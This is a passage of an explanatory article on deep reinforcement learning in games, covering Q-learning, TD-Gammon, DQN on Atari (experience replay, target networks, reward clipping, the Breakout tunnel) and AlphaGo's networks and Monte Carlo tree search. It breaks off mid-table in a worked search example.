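# Deep reinforcement learning on games from DQN to AlphaGo and Agent57: what each system added to agent behaviour and what stayed unexplained

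## Learning from reward, and why games became the test, up to 2013

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program stores what it learns in a deep neural network, a large adjustable function made of many layers of simple units. Between 2013 and 2020, a series of these programs, most of them from the London company DeepMind, learned to play Atari video games, Go, chess and shogi. The first, DQN, learned Atari games from the screen image. AlphaGo beat professional Go players. By 2020, Agent57 had outscored a reference human player on all 57 games in the usual Atari set.

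Those results are easy to state, but researchers have taken much longer to work out what the programs had learned and why they played as they did, and some of those questions are still open. The programs are based on a few ideas that are older than 2013.

### States, rewards and values

An agent is a program that learns to play a game from rewards. At each step it observes the game, which is in some situation, or state, then takes an action and receives a number, the reward. In an Atari game the reward is the change in the score since the last step. In Go it is usually zero until the game ends. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this kind of learning by two features: nobody tells the learner the right action, and an action may affect rewards that arrive much later. The second is harder to deal with, because a player who loses at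 Go on move 200 may have made the mistake on move 60.

What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), a number below 1, determines how far ahead the agent looks. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its weight and a reward a hundred steps away keeps almost none. At 0.99, the reward a hundred steps away keeps 37%.

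A policy is the rule that turns a state into a choice of action, or into probabilities over actions. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. Sutton and Barto stress that reward and value often differ. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value because rewarding states regularly follow it. The game supplies rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values from experience. Most of the methods in their book are ways of doing this efficiently.

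The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Write $Q^*$ for the action values under the best possible policy. They obey an equation that goes back to Richard Bellman's work on control problems in the 1950s:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the game. So the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent with the correct $Q^*$ could play perfectly without looking ahead, by picking the action with the highest value.

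### One update, with numbers

Q-learning is a way to find those numbers without being given them. Christopher Watkins's university, Royal Holloway, traces the algorithm to Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. After each step the agent corrects one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The first two terms in the bracket form the target, which is the right-hand side of Bellman's equation calculated with the agent's current estimates. The learning rate $\alpha$ (alpha) is the fraction of the distance to the target that the old estimate moves.

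Take a world with two rooms, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying in A pays 1. Moving from A to B pays nothing. Moving from B back to A pays 10, and staying in B pays nothing. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\alpha$ be 0.5, and start with every estimate at zero. Suppose the agent has already stayed in A once, which raised its estimate for that action to 0.5, and has then wandered into B. It now moves back to A and collects 10. The best estimate in A is 0.5, so the target is 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 10.45. The old estimate was 0, and the new one is half of 10.45, or 5.225. These are the first four steps in full:

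| Step | Room | Action | Reward | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | stay | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | Q(A, stay) = 0.5 |
| 2 | A | move | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Q(A, move) = 0 |
| 3 | B | move | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 10.45 | Q(B, move) = 5.225 |
| 4 | A | move | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5.225 = 4.70 | Q(A, move) = 2.35 |

At step 4 the agent receives no reward, but its estimate for moving from A rises because B now looks valuable. Delayed reward spreads backwards in this way, one step per visit. With enough practice, the estimates in A settle at about 47.4 for moving and 43.6 for staying.

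Steps 2 and 4 went against the agent's estimates, which at that point favoured staying. An agent that always took the higher-rated action would have stayed in A after step 1, collecting 1 each time, and would never have found the 10. So agents have to try actions they rate low. The usual method is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a random action with probability $\epsilon$. With two actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the agent picks the lower-rated one about once in twenty steps. This crude method is good enough here only because the reward of 10 is two moves away. Mathematicians have studied for decades how to balance trying new things against using what one knows, and Sutton and Barto describe the question as unresolved.

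The target uses the estimated value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. Q-learning therefore learns about the greedy policy while the agent follows a more exploratory one. This is called off-policy learning, and it also lets an agent learn from old experience. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) already noted that an agent that remembers its past steps can use each of them more than once.

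The agent in the example never had a description of the two rooms. Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it records how well actions have turned out but cannot predict what an action will lead to. A model-based agent can make such predictions, using a model it was given or has learned, and so can plan by considering possible futures before acting. Many game programs have a partial model. Sutton and Barto describe a tic-tac-toe learner that uses the rules to predict the board after each of its own moves but has no model of its opponent.

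Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning converges to the correct action values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the rewards are bounded, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof also assumes a look-up table with a separate entry for each state and action, and they warned that the method may not converge correctly with other representations. This was a serious restriction because the games of interest have too many states for a table. Backgammon has roughly $10^{20}$ positions. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours, so the number of possible images has more than 70,000 digits. An agent for such games will hardly ever see the same state twice, so it has to generalise from similar states.

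### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM, had done so with great success. Its neural network took in a backgammon position and estimated each side's chances of winning normally or by a gammon, which counts double. As Tesauro reported in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), the network chose the moves for both sides by scoring every legal move and playing the best. After each move, training shifted the network's evaluation of the earlier position towards its evaluation of the later one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. This is the same principle as Q-learning, applied to positions instead of actions.

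The network started with random weights, so it played its first games at random. Games between random players often take several hundred moves, and sometimes several thousand, compared with 50 or 60 for people. Within a few thousand games, the network had still learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed enemy pieces and not leaving its own exposed. After 200,000 games, a version that saw only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The versions that played against masters also used Neurogammon's hand-designed features, which encoded expert concepts. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players in 1991, and version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

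Later writers rate TD-Gammon a little more highly. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced DQN, write that TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level entirely through reinforcement learning and self-play. Sutton and Barto also write that it eventually surpassed the best human players. But the match results up to 1995 show near parity, and the strong versions had human knowledge in their inputs and, from version 2.0, used a shallow search.

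TD-Gammon not only played backgammon well but also changed how experts played it. For thirty years nearly all of them had answered an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", placing a lone piece where it might well be hit but would become a strong point if it survived. TD-Gammon rated advancing one of the rearmost pieces higher. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program played out both choices thousands of times, and slotting did worse. This evidence was somewhat circular, because it used the program's own play to test the program's choice of move. But a few leading players tried the new move and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from serious play.

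Tesauro could explain some of this success but said that a complete understanding was far off. He found that the network could rank moves well even though its evaluations were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which seems too much for master-level choices. The candidate moves in any one position lead to very similar boards, so the errors were nearly equal and cancelled when the program compared the moves.

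He also thought the dice helped a good deal. They push the learner into varied positions. In a game without chance, a self-taught program may stay within a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Together with the rule that pieces move only forward, the dice bring even randomly played games to an end, so the program always has a result to learn from. They also make the chance of winning change smoothly with small changes on the board, which is easier for a network to fit than the abrupt wins and losses of chess.

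All of this suggested that backgammon suited the method unusually well, and later results seemed to confirm it. Early attempts to repeat the result in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and Mnih and colleagues recall a widespread belief that the approach worked only in backgammon. Researchers had also shown that Q-learning could diverge when combined with a nonlinear function such as a neural network, meaning that its estimates could grow without limit instead of settling. Bradtke noted in a paper from the early 1990s that the few convergence proofs then available covered only look-up tables and linear functions. Most of the field used linear functions because they had better convergence guarantees.

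A linear function multiplies each feature of a situation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a feature counts the same whatever surrounds it. Tesauro gave the example of holding the seventh point on a backgammon board, which helps early on, when it blocks the opponent, but is a liability once a player's other pieces are all home. A linear learner can represent this change only if a person supplies the combination as a feature.

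### Atari as a common test

Board games had been a favourite test since Claude Shannon's proposal for a chess program and Arthur Samuel's checkers player. They demand skill, the result is clear, and a computer can simulate them quickly, so a learner's practice is limited only by the computing power available. Yet success at one board game is weak evidence of a general method, as researchers had learned after TD-Gammon. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) addressed this problem with an interface through which one program could play hundreds of games written for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s.

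The games were chosen for three reasons. They vary enough that doing well on many of them is some evidence of generality. Each is interesting in its own right because it was designed to challenge people. And their makers had no stake in artificial intelligence research, so no experimenter could have shaped the tasks to suit a method, even unknowingly. An agent receives the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, at 60 images a second, and chooses among at most 18 joystick and button actions.

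The third reason addresses bias from researchers, but not flaws in the games themselves. Mnih and colleagues describe earlier work that used an evolutionary method to produce a separate network for each game. After repeated training on sequences that never varied, these networks could exploit design flaws in several games.

Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another. Pong runs from −21 to 21, while scores in Chopper Command can come close to a million. To compare results across games, researchers came to use the human-normalised score:

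$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random play's score}}$$

If random play earns 200 points, the human 1,200 and the agent 900, the agent stands at 70%. The figure can exceed 100% or fall below zero. It also depends on which human is used for comparison. Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner. In Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, an account of DQN, 100% represents a professional games tester, a standard that Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, considers too low. For two-player games such as chess and Go, the usual measure is the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results, so a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 200 about 76%.

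The first learning agents that Bellemare and colleagues tested on the new platform used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. The agents estimated values with linear functions over hand-designed features, such as whether a given colour appears in a given block of the screen. Follow-up work raised the scores by using more features. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a current textbook, the advance of 2013 was that DQN went from raw pixels to joystick actions without hand-crafted features.

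## DQN, 2013 to 2015: one algorithm learns 49 Atari games from the screen

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a deep neural network in place of the look-up table. DeepMind's researchers first presented it in a December 2013 workshop paper that covered seven Atari games. A *Nature* article in February 2015 covered 49, with a larger network, longer training and one new component that made learning more stable.

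### Seven games in 2013

For the workshop paper, Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each game, using the same design and settings throughout except for one detail in Space Invaders. Each network received the screen image, the changes in score, the set of possible actions and a signal when a game ended. The table compares DQN's average scores with those of random play, the better of two earlier learners that used linear functions, and a human expert after about two hours of play on each game.

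| Game | Random play | Linear learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the linear learners on every game, even though they had the advantage of inputs that separated moving objects from the background and treated each of the Atari's 128 colours as a separate channel. Many Atari games give each type of object its own colour, so the colour channels nearly labelled the objects. Among earlier methods, only the evolutionary one beat DQN on any game. Its highest score in a single game of Space Invaders was 1,720, compared with 1,075 for DQN.

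DQN also outscored the human expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It scored far below the expert at Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues said were harder because they require strategies that extend over long time scales.

None of the seven runs diverged, although the method had no guarantee against it. Scores fluctuated so much during training that progress was hard to see, but the network's average predicted value for a fixed set of situations rose much more smoothly.

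### From the screen to action values

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* article by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, describes the 2015 version in full. The program shrinks each colour image to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels. Some Atari objects appear only in every other frame because the console couldn't draw many at once, so the program takes the brighter value of each pixel from two consecutive frames.

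One image does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network receives a stack of four images, taken four emulator frames apart and spanning a fifth of a second of play.

Three convolutional layers process the stack. Each layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, the second has 64 of 4 × 4, and the third has 64 of 3 × 3. A layer of 512 units then combines their results, and the output layer estimates $Q(s,a)$ for each available action. There are 4 to 18 actions, depending on the game.

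DQN computes the values of all actions in one run of the network, whereas some earlier designs took the action as an input and needed a separate run for each one. The agent then chooses an action epsilon-greedily, with epsilon falling from 1 to 0.1 early in training and staying there.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

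Here $\theta$ (theta) is the current weights and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of them. The expression in round brackets is the gap between the Q-learning target and the current estimate. Each update changes the weights a little in the direction that shrinks the square of that gap.

Unlike a correction to a look-up table, which changes one entry, a correction to a neural network also changes the estimates for many other situations. This means the network can generalise to screens it has never received, but it also makes training unstable. Silver, one of DQN's creators, gives two reasons in his conference slides, *Tutorial*, why Q-learning with a neural network diverges, and DQN has a remedy for each. Successive samples of play resemble each other, and the targets move as the network learns.

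### Experience replay and the target network

Experience replay addresses the similarity between samples. After every step, the agent stores the situation, its action, the reward and the next situation. The memory holds the latest million steps, about 18 hours of play. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) reports that every fourth step, the agent draws 32 stored steps at random and makes one update from them. It therefore uses each step about eight times on average before a newer one overwrites it.

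Experience replay dates from Long-Ji Lin's work in the early 1990s. According to Roderick and colleagues, researchers had mostly used it to spread rewards back to earlier states faster. In DQN it also prevents a feedback loop between the agent's behaviour and its training data. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that currently prefers to move left. Without replay, nearly all its training data come from the left side of the screen. If an update then makes it prefer the right, the data shift to the right side too, and the network may get stuck or diverge. Replay prevents this by training on random samples from a long memory, which mix data from many past phases of behaviour. The agent must therefore learn from actions chosen by older versions of itself, which is possible because Q-learning is off-policy.

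The target network is the older copy, $\theta^-$. The 2013 version calculated its targets with the weights it was training. The 2015 version used a frozen copy and replaced it only at long intervals, set at 10,000.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and gives one state the value $w$ and the next state the value $2w$. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the first state is 1.98$w$, which is above its current estimate whenever $w$ is positive. If each update moves the estimate halfway to the target, $w$ grows from 1 to 1.49, 2.22, 3.31 and onward without limit, because every correction also raises the target.

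With a frozen copy, the target stays at 1.98 until the next replacement, so the growth is much slower, though in this extreme case it still does not stop. Mnih and colleagues say only that the copy makes divergence much less likely.

They tested both components by removing them. For these tests they trained agents on five games for 10 million steps instead of 50 million, tried three learning rates, and reported the highest average score. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, a Stanford course, reproduces the results in rounded form:

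| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Linear function with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

In Breakout, an agent without replay learned almost nothing. Replay mattered more than the target network in four of the games, but in Seaquest the target network alone did slightly better than replay alone. Agents with both did best in every game, by a wide margin in River Raid and Seaquest.

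With both replay and a target network, the deep network scored 317 at Breakout and the linear function scored 3. Brunskill concludes that a deep network by itself sometimes made performance worse, but this rests on an unfair comparison between linear agents that had both components and a deep network that had neither. The table is also flawed, because the other settings came from the complete system and may not have suited the reduced ones.

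Even the complete system's performance was unstable during training. Roderick and colleagues, who rebuilt DQN at Brown University, write that an agent averaging over 400 points at Breakout may average only about 200 after much more training. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the network that scored best in tests during training.

Part of the problem is that more accurate values can produce worse play. Suppose two actions are truly worth 2 and 3, and the network estimates them at 0 and 1. Both estimates are 2 too low, but the agent still picks the better action. An update that changes the estimates to 2 and 1 corrects the first estimate, but the agent now picks the worse action. Silver lists later fixes that together tripled DQN's mean score.

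### Clipped rewards, repeated actions and lost lives

During training, DQN counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. This reward clipping let it use the same learning rate for all the games. Without it, a learning rate that suits Pong would be far too large for a game that awards thousands of points at a time. The reported results use the games' actual scores.

Clipping rewards changes what the agent learns to do. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, but clipping reduces the reward to 1. A dot also counts as 1, so two dots are worth more than one ghost. Since most Atari rewards are larger than 1, the agent in effect learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size.

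Clipping rewards did less harm than one might expect, and two later papers discuss why. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that many Atari games are designed so that a player does well by collecting many rewards of any size. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that clipping can make a game easier to learn when the number of rewards is a good stand-in for their sum, but can lead to poor play otherwise.

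Van Hasselt and colleagues regard reward clipping as knowledge about Atari that the designers built in. That seems right, and it slightly weakens the claim that DQN is a general method. Later agents, including Agent57, mostly compressed large values instead, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, which makes 15 decisions a second. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so the agent can play about four times as many games in the same computing time. Space Invaders was the exception in 2013. Its lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to an agent that saw only every fourth frame, so Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for that game. In 2015 they combined two consecutive frames, which removed the need for this exception.

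Action repeat also determines how far ahead the agent looks in playing time, because the discount factor of 0.99 was applied per decision. A reward about seven seconds away keeps 37% of its weight, and a reward a minute away keeps about 0.01%.

In games with several lives, DQN's training treated the loss of a life as the end of the game, a setting that received little attention in the *Nature* article. This teaches the agent that no reward can follow the loss of a life. Roderick and colleagues found the setting essential to matching DQN's scores. At Seaquest, agents trained with it did better throughout. At Breakout, they learned much faster. Agents trained without it caught up on average about halfway through training, but their scores varied much more. People also know that losing a life is bad, as Roderick and colleagues say, but a robot in the real world would not get such a convenient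 signal.

### The results on 49 games

Mnih and colleagues chose the settings by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and kept them fixed for the other 44. The same algorithm learned all 49 games, but it trained a new network from random weights for each one, so no network could play them all and nothing learned in one game helped in another.

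Each network trained for 50 million frames, counted after action repeat, which equals 200 million emulator frames or about 38 days of continuous play. For the final scores, each agent played 30 games of up to five minutes. It still acted at random 5% of the time, and each game began with a random delay, which made it harder to succeed by repeating one memorised sequence of actions.

The professional games tester who set the 100% mark practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds, also of up to five minutes. The tester used the same emulator with the sound off and could not pause, save or reload. DQN had more than 450 times as much practice, but it had to learn from scratch what a ball or an enemy looks like, which the tester already knew.

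DQN scored higher than the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It reached more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 games, a level Mnih and colleagues called "comparable" to the tester's. It matched or beat the tester on 23 of those 29 games and reached between 76% and 98% of the tester's score on the other six.

DQN's score as a percentage of human performance depends on which person it is compared with. Its average of 1,976 at Space Invaders is 121% on the scale set by the 2015 tester, who averaged 1,652. The same result would be 51% on a scale set by the expert in the 2013 paper, who scored 3,690. The two people played under different conditions, so the test rules may account for part of the difference.

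The main result held up when Roderick and colleagues independently reimplemented DQN. Their version averaged 19.7 points at Pong, 339 at Breakout and 6,309 at Seaquest, compared with 18.9, 401 and 5,286 for the original.

DQN mainly added fast, accurate reactions to agent behaviour, across games that have little in common. It did well at River Raid, a shooting game with a scrolling landscape, at Boxing, and at Enduro, a car race drawn in perspective. Instead of using hand-designed features, it learned filters from reward alone, and the same procedure produced useful filters for each of these games.

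DQN scored poorly in games where rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores underground rooms, the tester averaged 4,367 points and DQN averaged 0. In Private Eye, DQN reached about 2.5% of the tester's level. Mnih and colleagues attributed such failures to a lack of long-term planning.

The agent faces a simpler problem earlier if random actions almost never lead to a reward. Nearly every target the network trains on is then zero apart from the network's own errors, so it has almost nothing to learn from. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) therefore started their agents from points that human players had reached in these two games, and the agents scored substantially higher than earlier learners. Agents that explored Montezuma's Revenge from its normal starting point began to make progress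 in 2016.

### The Breakout tunnel

The best-known behaviour in the *Nature* article comes from Breakout. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, each of which disappears when hit. After enough training, DQN dug a tunnel through one side of the wall. The ball then went through to the space above and bounced around there, destroying many bricks without the paddle having to hit it again. Mnih and colleagues called this the optimal strategy and a relatively long-term one, and two of them described it as "surprisingly far-sighted" in a post for Google Research.

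They also plotted the network's predicted value during one such game. While the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, the predicted value was about 17, with a small peak at each hit. It rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through and exceeded 23 once the ball was above the wall.

Each brick counts equally in those values, however many points it was worth in the game, because training clipped the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that will hit a brick every 0.4 seconds from then on should predict a value of 17, and one that will hit a brick every 0.3 seconds should predict 23. The prediction rose to 21 before the ball had got through, so the network had learned to associate a nearly finished tunnel with more reward soon.

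Ordinary Q-learning can explain how DQN learned that. Random moves and lucky bounces sometimes open a gap at the side, and the ball then earns many rewards quickly. Updates first raise the value of states where the ball is above the wall, then states where a gap is almost open, and then the paddle movements that lead there. Delayed reward spreads backward as it did in the two-room example, but over many more states.

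Roderick and colleagues explain that the last part of this process is difficult because a ball sent in any direction will usually hit a brick. Aiming makes hardly any difference to the next reward, so the action values are nearly equal and a tiny error can reverse their order.

They compared their best network with one that performed badly late in training, using the same two screens from early in a Breakout game. In the first screen, the paddle could still reach the ball after any move, and the two networks gave very similar values but preferred different actions. In the second, only a move to the left would save the ball, and the values were much further apart. So it is fairly clear how DQN learned to return the ball, but less clear how it learned to aim well enough to make a tunnel. The *Nature* article reports no test of whether it was aiming at all.

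### What the value curves and maps showed

Mnih and colleagues offered their plots of predicted value as evidence that the networks had learned how a game develops. In the 2013 paper, the predicted value in Seaquest jumps when an enemy appears, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit it, and falls back once the enemy is gone.

The curve for Pong is more informative because it shows each action separately. While the ball is still some way off, all actions have a value of about 0.7. As the ball approaches, "up" keeps a high value and "down" falls to −0.9, since moving down would now lose the point. The network evidently distinguishes good moves from bad ones when the choice matters.

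Mnih and colleagues also examined the network's last hidden layer with t-SNE, a method that turns points with many coordinates into a flat map on which close neighbours stay close. They recorded the activity of the layer's 512 units at each state while DQN played Space Invaders for two hours. Screens that looked alike mostly lay near each other on the map.

Some screens that look different were also neighbours when the network predicted similar rewards for them. Near the end of a level, for instance, screens lay together despite differences in the orange bunkers that shelter the player. Mnih and colleagues' explanation is that the bunkers no longer matter much by then. The network also gave high values to both full screens of enemies and nearly empty ones, which they think is because it had learned that clearing a screen brings a new, full one.

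A second map added states from half an hour of human play. The states from human play and DQN play had a similar layout and partly overlapped, and Mnih and colleagues concluded that what the network had learned also applied to situations from another player's games.

These maps suggest that the network groups screens by expected reward as well as by appearance. This is roughly what we would expect from its design, because the output layer calculates the action values directly from those 512 units. The maps cannot show why two screens are neighbours. A network that had learned that bunkers lose their importance could produce the same map as one that simply responded to the small number of enemies left.

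The Breakout curve also doesn't show whether DQN intended to dig a tunnel. An agent with that intention would choose shots because they open a tunnel, and would choose different shots if the wall were different. The curve shows the predicted value of the states DQN reached, but doesn't compare the shot it played with the others it could have played. The predicted value would rise in the same way if DQN had picked up a habit of standing in certain places that happened to wear away one side of the wall, and the network had learned to predict what follows.

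DQN's design also leaves little room for planning in the usual sense. It has no model to predict where a shot will lead, and its input covers only a fifth of a second, so only the state of the screen carries over from one bounce to the next. A network might still have learned to recognise a half-dug tunnel and aim for it wherever it appeared. Distinguishing that from a habit requires an experiment that changes the wall, and researchers later ran some in which they moved the tunnel.

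## AlphaGo, 2015 and 2016: learned judgement combined with search

Unlike DQN, a Go program can work out what its moves will lead to, because the rules determine the board position after any sequence of moves. There are far too many sequences to examine them all, so DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which ones to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions.

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 × 19 grid, or passing. A stone or connected group is removed when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it, and no move may recreate an earlier position. After both players pass, the player with more stones and surrounded points wins, counting a bonus White receives for moving second (7.5 points in AlphaGo's matches).

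A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the *Nature* article that introduced AlphaGo. Checking every continuation would mean about $250^{150}$ sequences, a number with 360 digits. For chess, with about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, the number has 124 digits. Chess programs can't check every continuation either, but they can stop after some moves and score the position with a hand-written formula, and nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go.

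AlphaGo made the search smaller by learning to estimate who is winning and to predict which moves are plausible. The estimate lets it stop early instead of playing every line to the end, and the predictions let it ignore most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position.

### Learning from people, then from self-play

Silver and colleagues began by training a 13-layer convolutional network to predict the next human move, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an internet Go server. The network assigns a probability to every legal move. On positions held back from training, its most probable move matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

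The program that played matches used a smaller network with an accuracy of 55.4%. The more accurate network averaged its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board, so it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5. When the two networks played each other without search, the slower one won 69% of the games. When they were used inside AlphaGo's search, the slower one won only 5%, because the search could examine far fewer positions in the same time.

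The network's input also contained some knowledge of Go. Besides the stones and the recent moves, it included how many empty points were next to each group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a "ladder", a long chase across the board, would succeed. With search, a version that received only the stones and recent moves won 34% of its games against the full version.

In the second stage, a copy of the imitating network improved by self-play. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, since training against a single opponent might have taught it tricks that worked only there. After each game, training changed the network's weights $\rho$ (rho) in this direction:

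$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the move it played at step $t$, and $z_t$ is 1 if the player who made that move won and −1 if that player lost. Training makes all the winner's moves more likely and all the loser's moves less likely. Good moves in lost games therefore become less likely too, but over many games good moves turn up more often on the winning side. Such methods, called policy gradients, adjust action probabilities directly and need no table or network of action values.

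This stage took one day and about 1.3 million games. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator. Without doing any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. Pachi simulated 100,000 games before each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

### Why the value network first memorised games

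In the third stage, Silver and colleagues trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. They first trained it on complete human games, and it did badly on new ones, with a mean squared error of 0.37 on test positions compared with 0.19 on training positions.

A game of 200 moves provides 200 positions but only one result. Successive positions differ by a single stone, and all of them have that result as their training target. A large network can therefore reduce its training error by memorising who won each game, without learning what makes a position good. Random sampling like DQN's would not have been enough to prevent this, because positions from the same game would still have shared a target.

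Silver and colleagues instead trained on one position from each of 30 million self-play games. In each game, the imitating network played up to a randomly chosen move, the program made that move completely at random from the legal ones, and the stronger self-play network finished the game. The training set included only the position just after the random move, together with the final result. The early moves and the random one made the positions more varied, and the strong play afterwards made the result a better guide to who had been ahead.

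The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on test positions, so the network had almost stopped memorising. It predicts how often the player to move would win if two copies of the self-play network finished the game, which is narrower than the chance of winning in general.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Before AlphaGo, Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search for about a decade. The method builds on an older technique, the rollout, in which a program plays a position to the end with quick, rough moves and records who wins. One rollout is a poor estimate of who will win, but the average of thousands is useful. The best of these programs had reached strong amateur level by guiding the search with predictors of human moves that were simpler than AlphaGo's.

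AlphaGo used a fast policy for its rollouts. It matched human moves only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds to choose one, compared with 3 milliseconds for the large network. The search grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. It repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows the most promising branch at each position, for whichever player is to move, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
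2. **Expansion.** If enough simulations have passed through that branch, the program adds the new position to the tree. The imitating network then gives every legal move there a prior probability.
3. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates the result from the position at the edge, and a rollout plays it out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two equally.
4. **Backup.** The program adds this evaluation to the running average of every move on the path and increases each move's visit count by one.

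"Most promising" in the first step means the move with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of move $a$ in position $s$ so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $P(s,a)$ is the move's prior probability, $N(s,a)$ is its visit count, and the sum is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant $c$, which was 5 in AlphaGo, determines how much the search explores.

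The second term is an exploration bonus. It is larger for moves to which the imitating network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as a move collects visits, so the averages eventually matter more than the network's probabilities. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, which may come from a few lucky evaluations.

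A hypothetical position has three candidate moves. A and B are natural moves with priors of 60% and just under 40%, and C has a prior of 0.01%. The evaluation is always 0.10 after A, 0 after B and 0.30 after C, which correspond to winning chances of 55%, 50% and 65%. An untried move counts as 0.

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
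| 100 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 8,522 | 1,478 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.050 |
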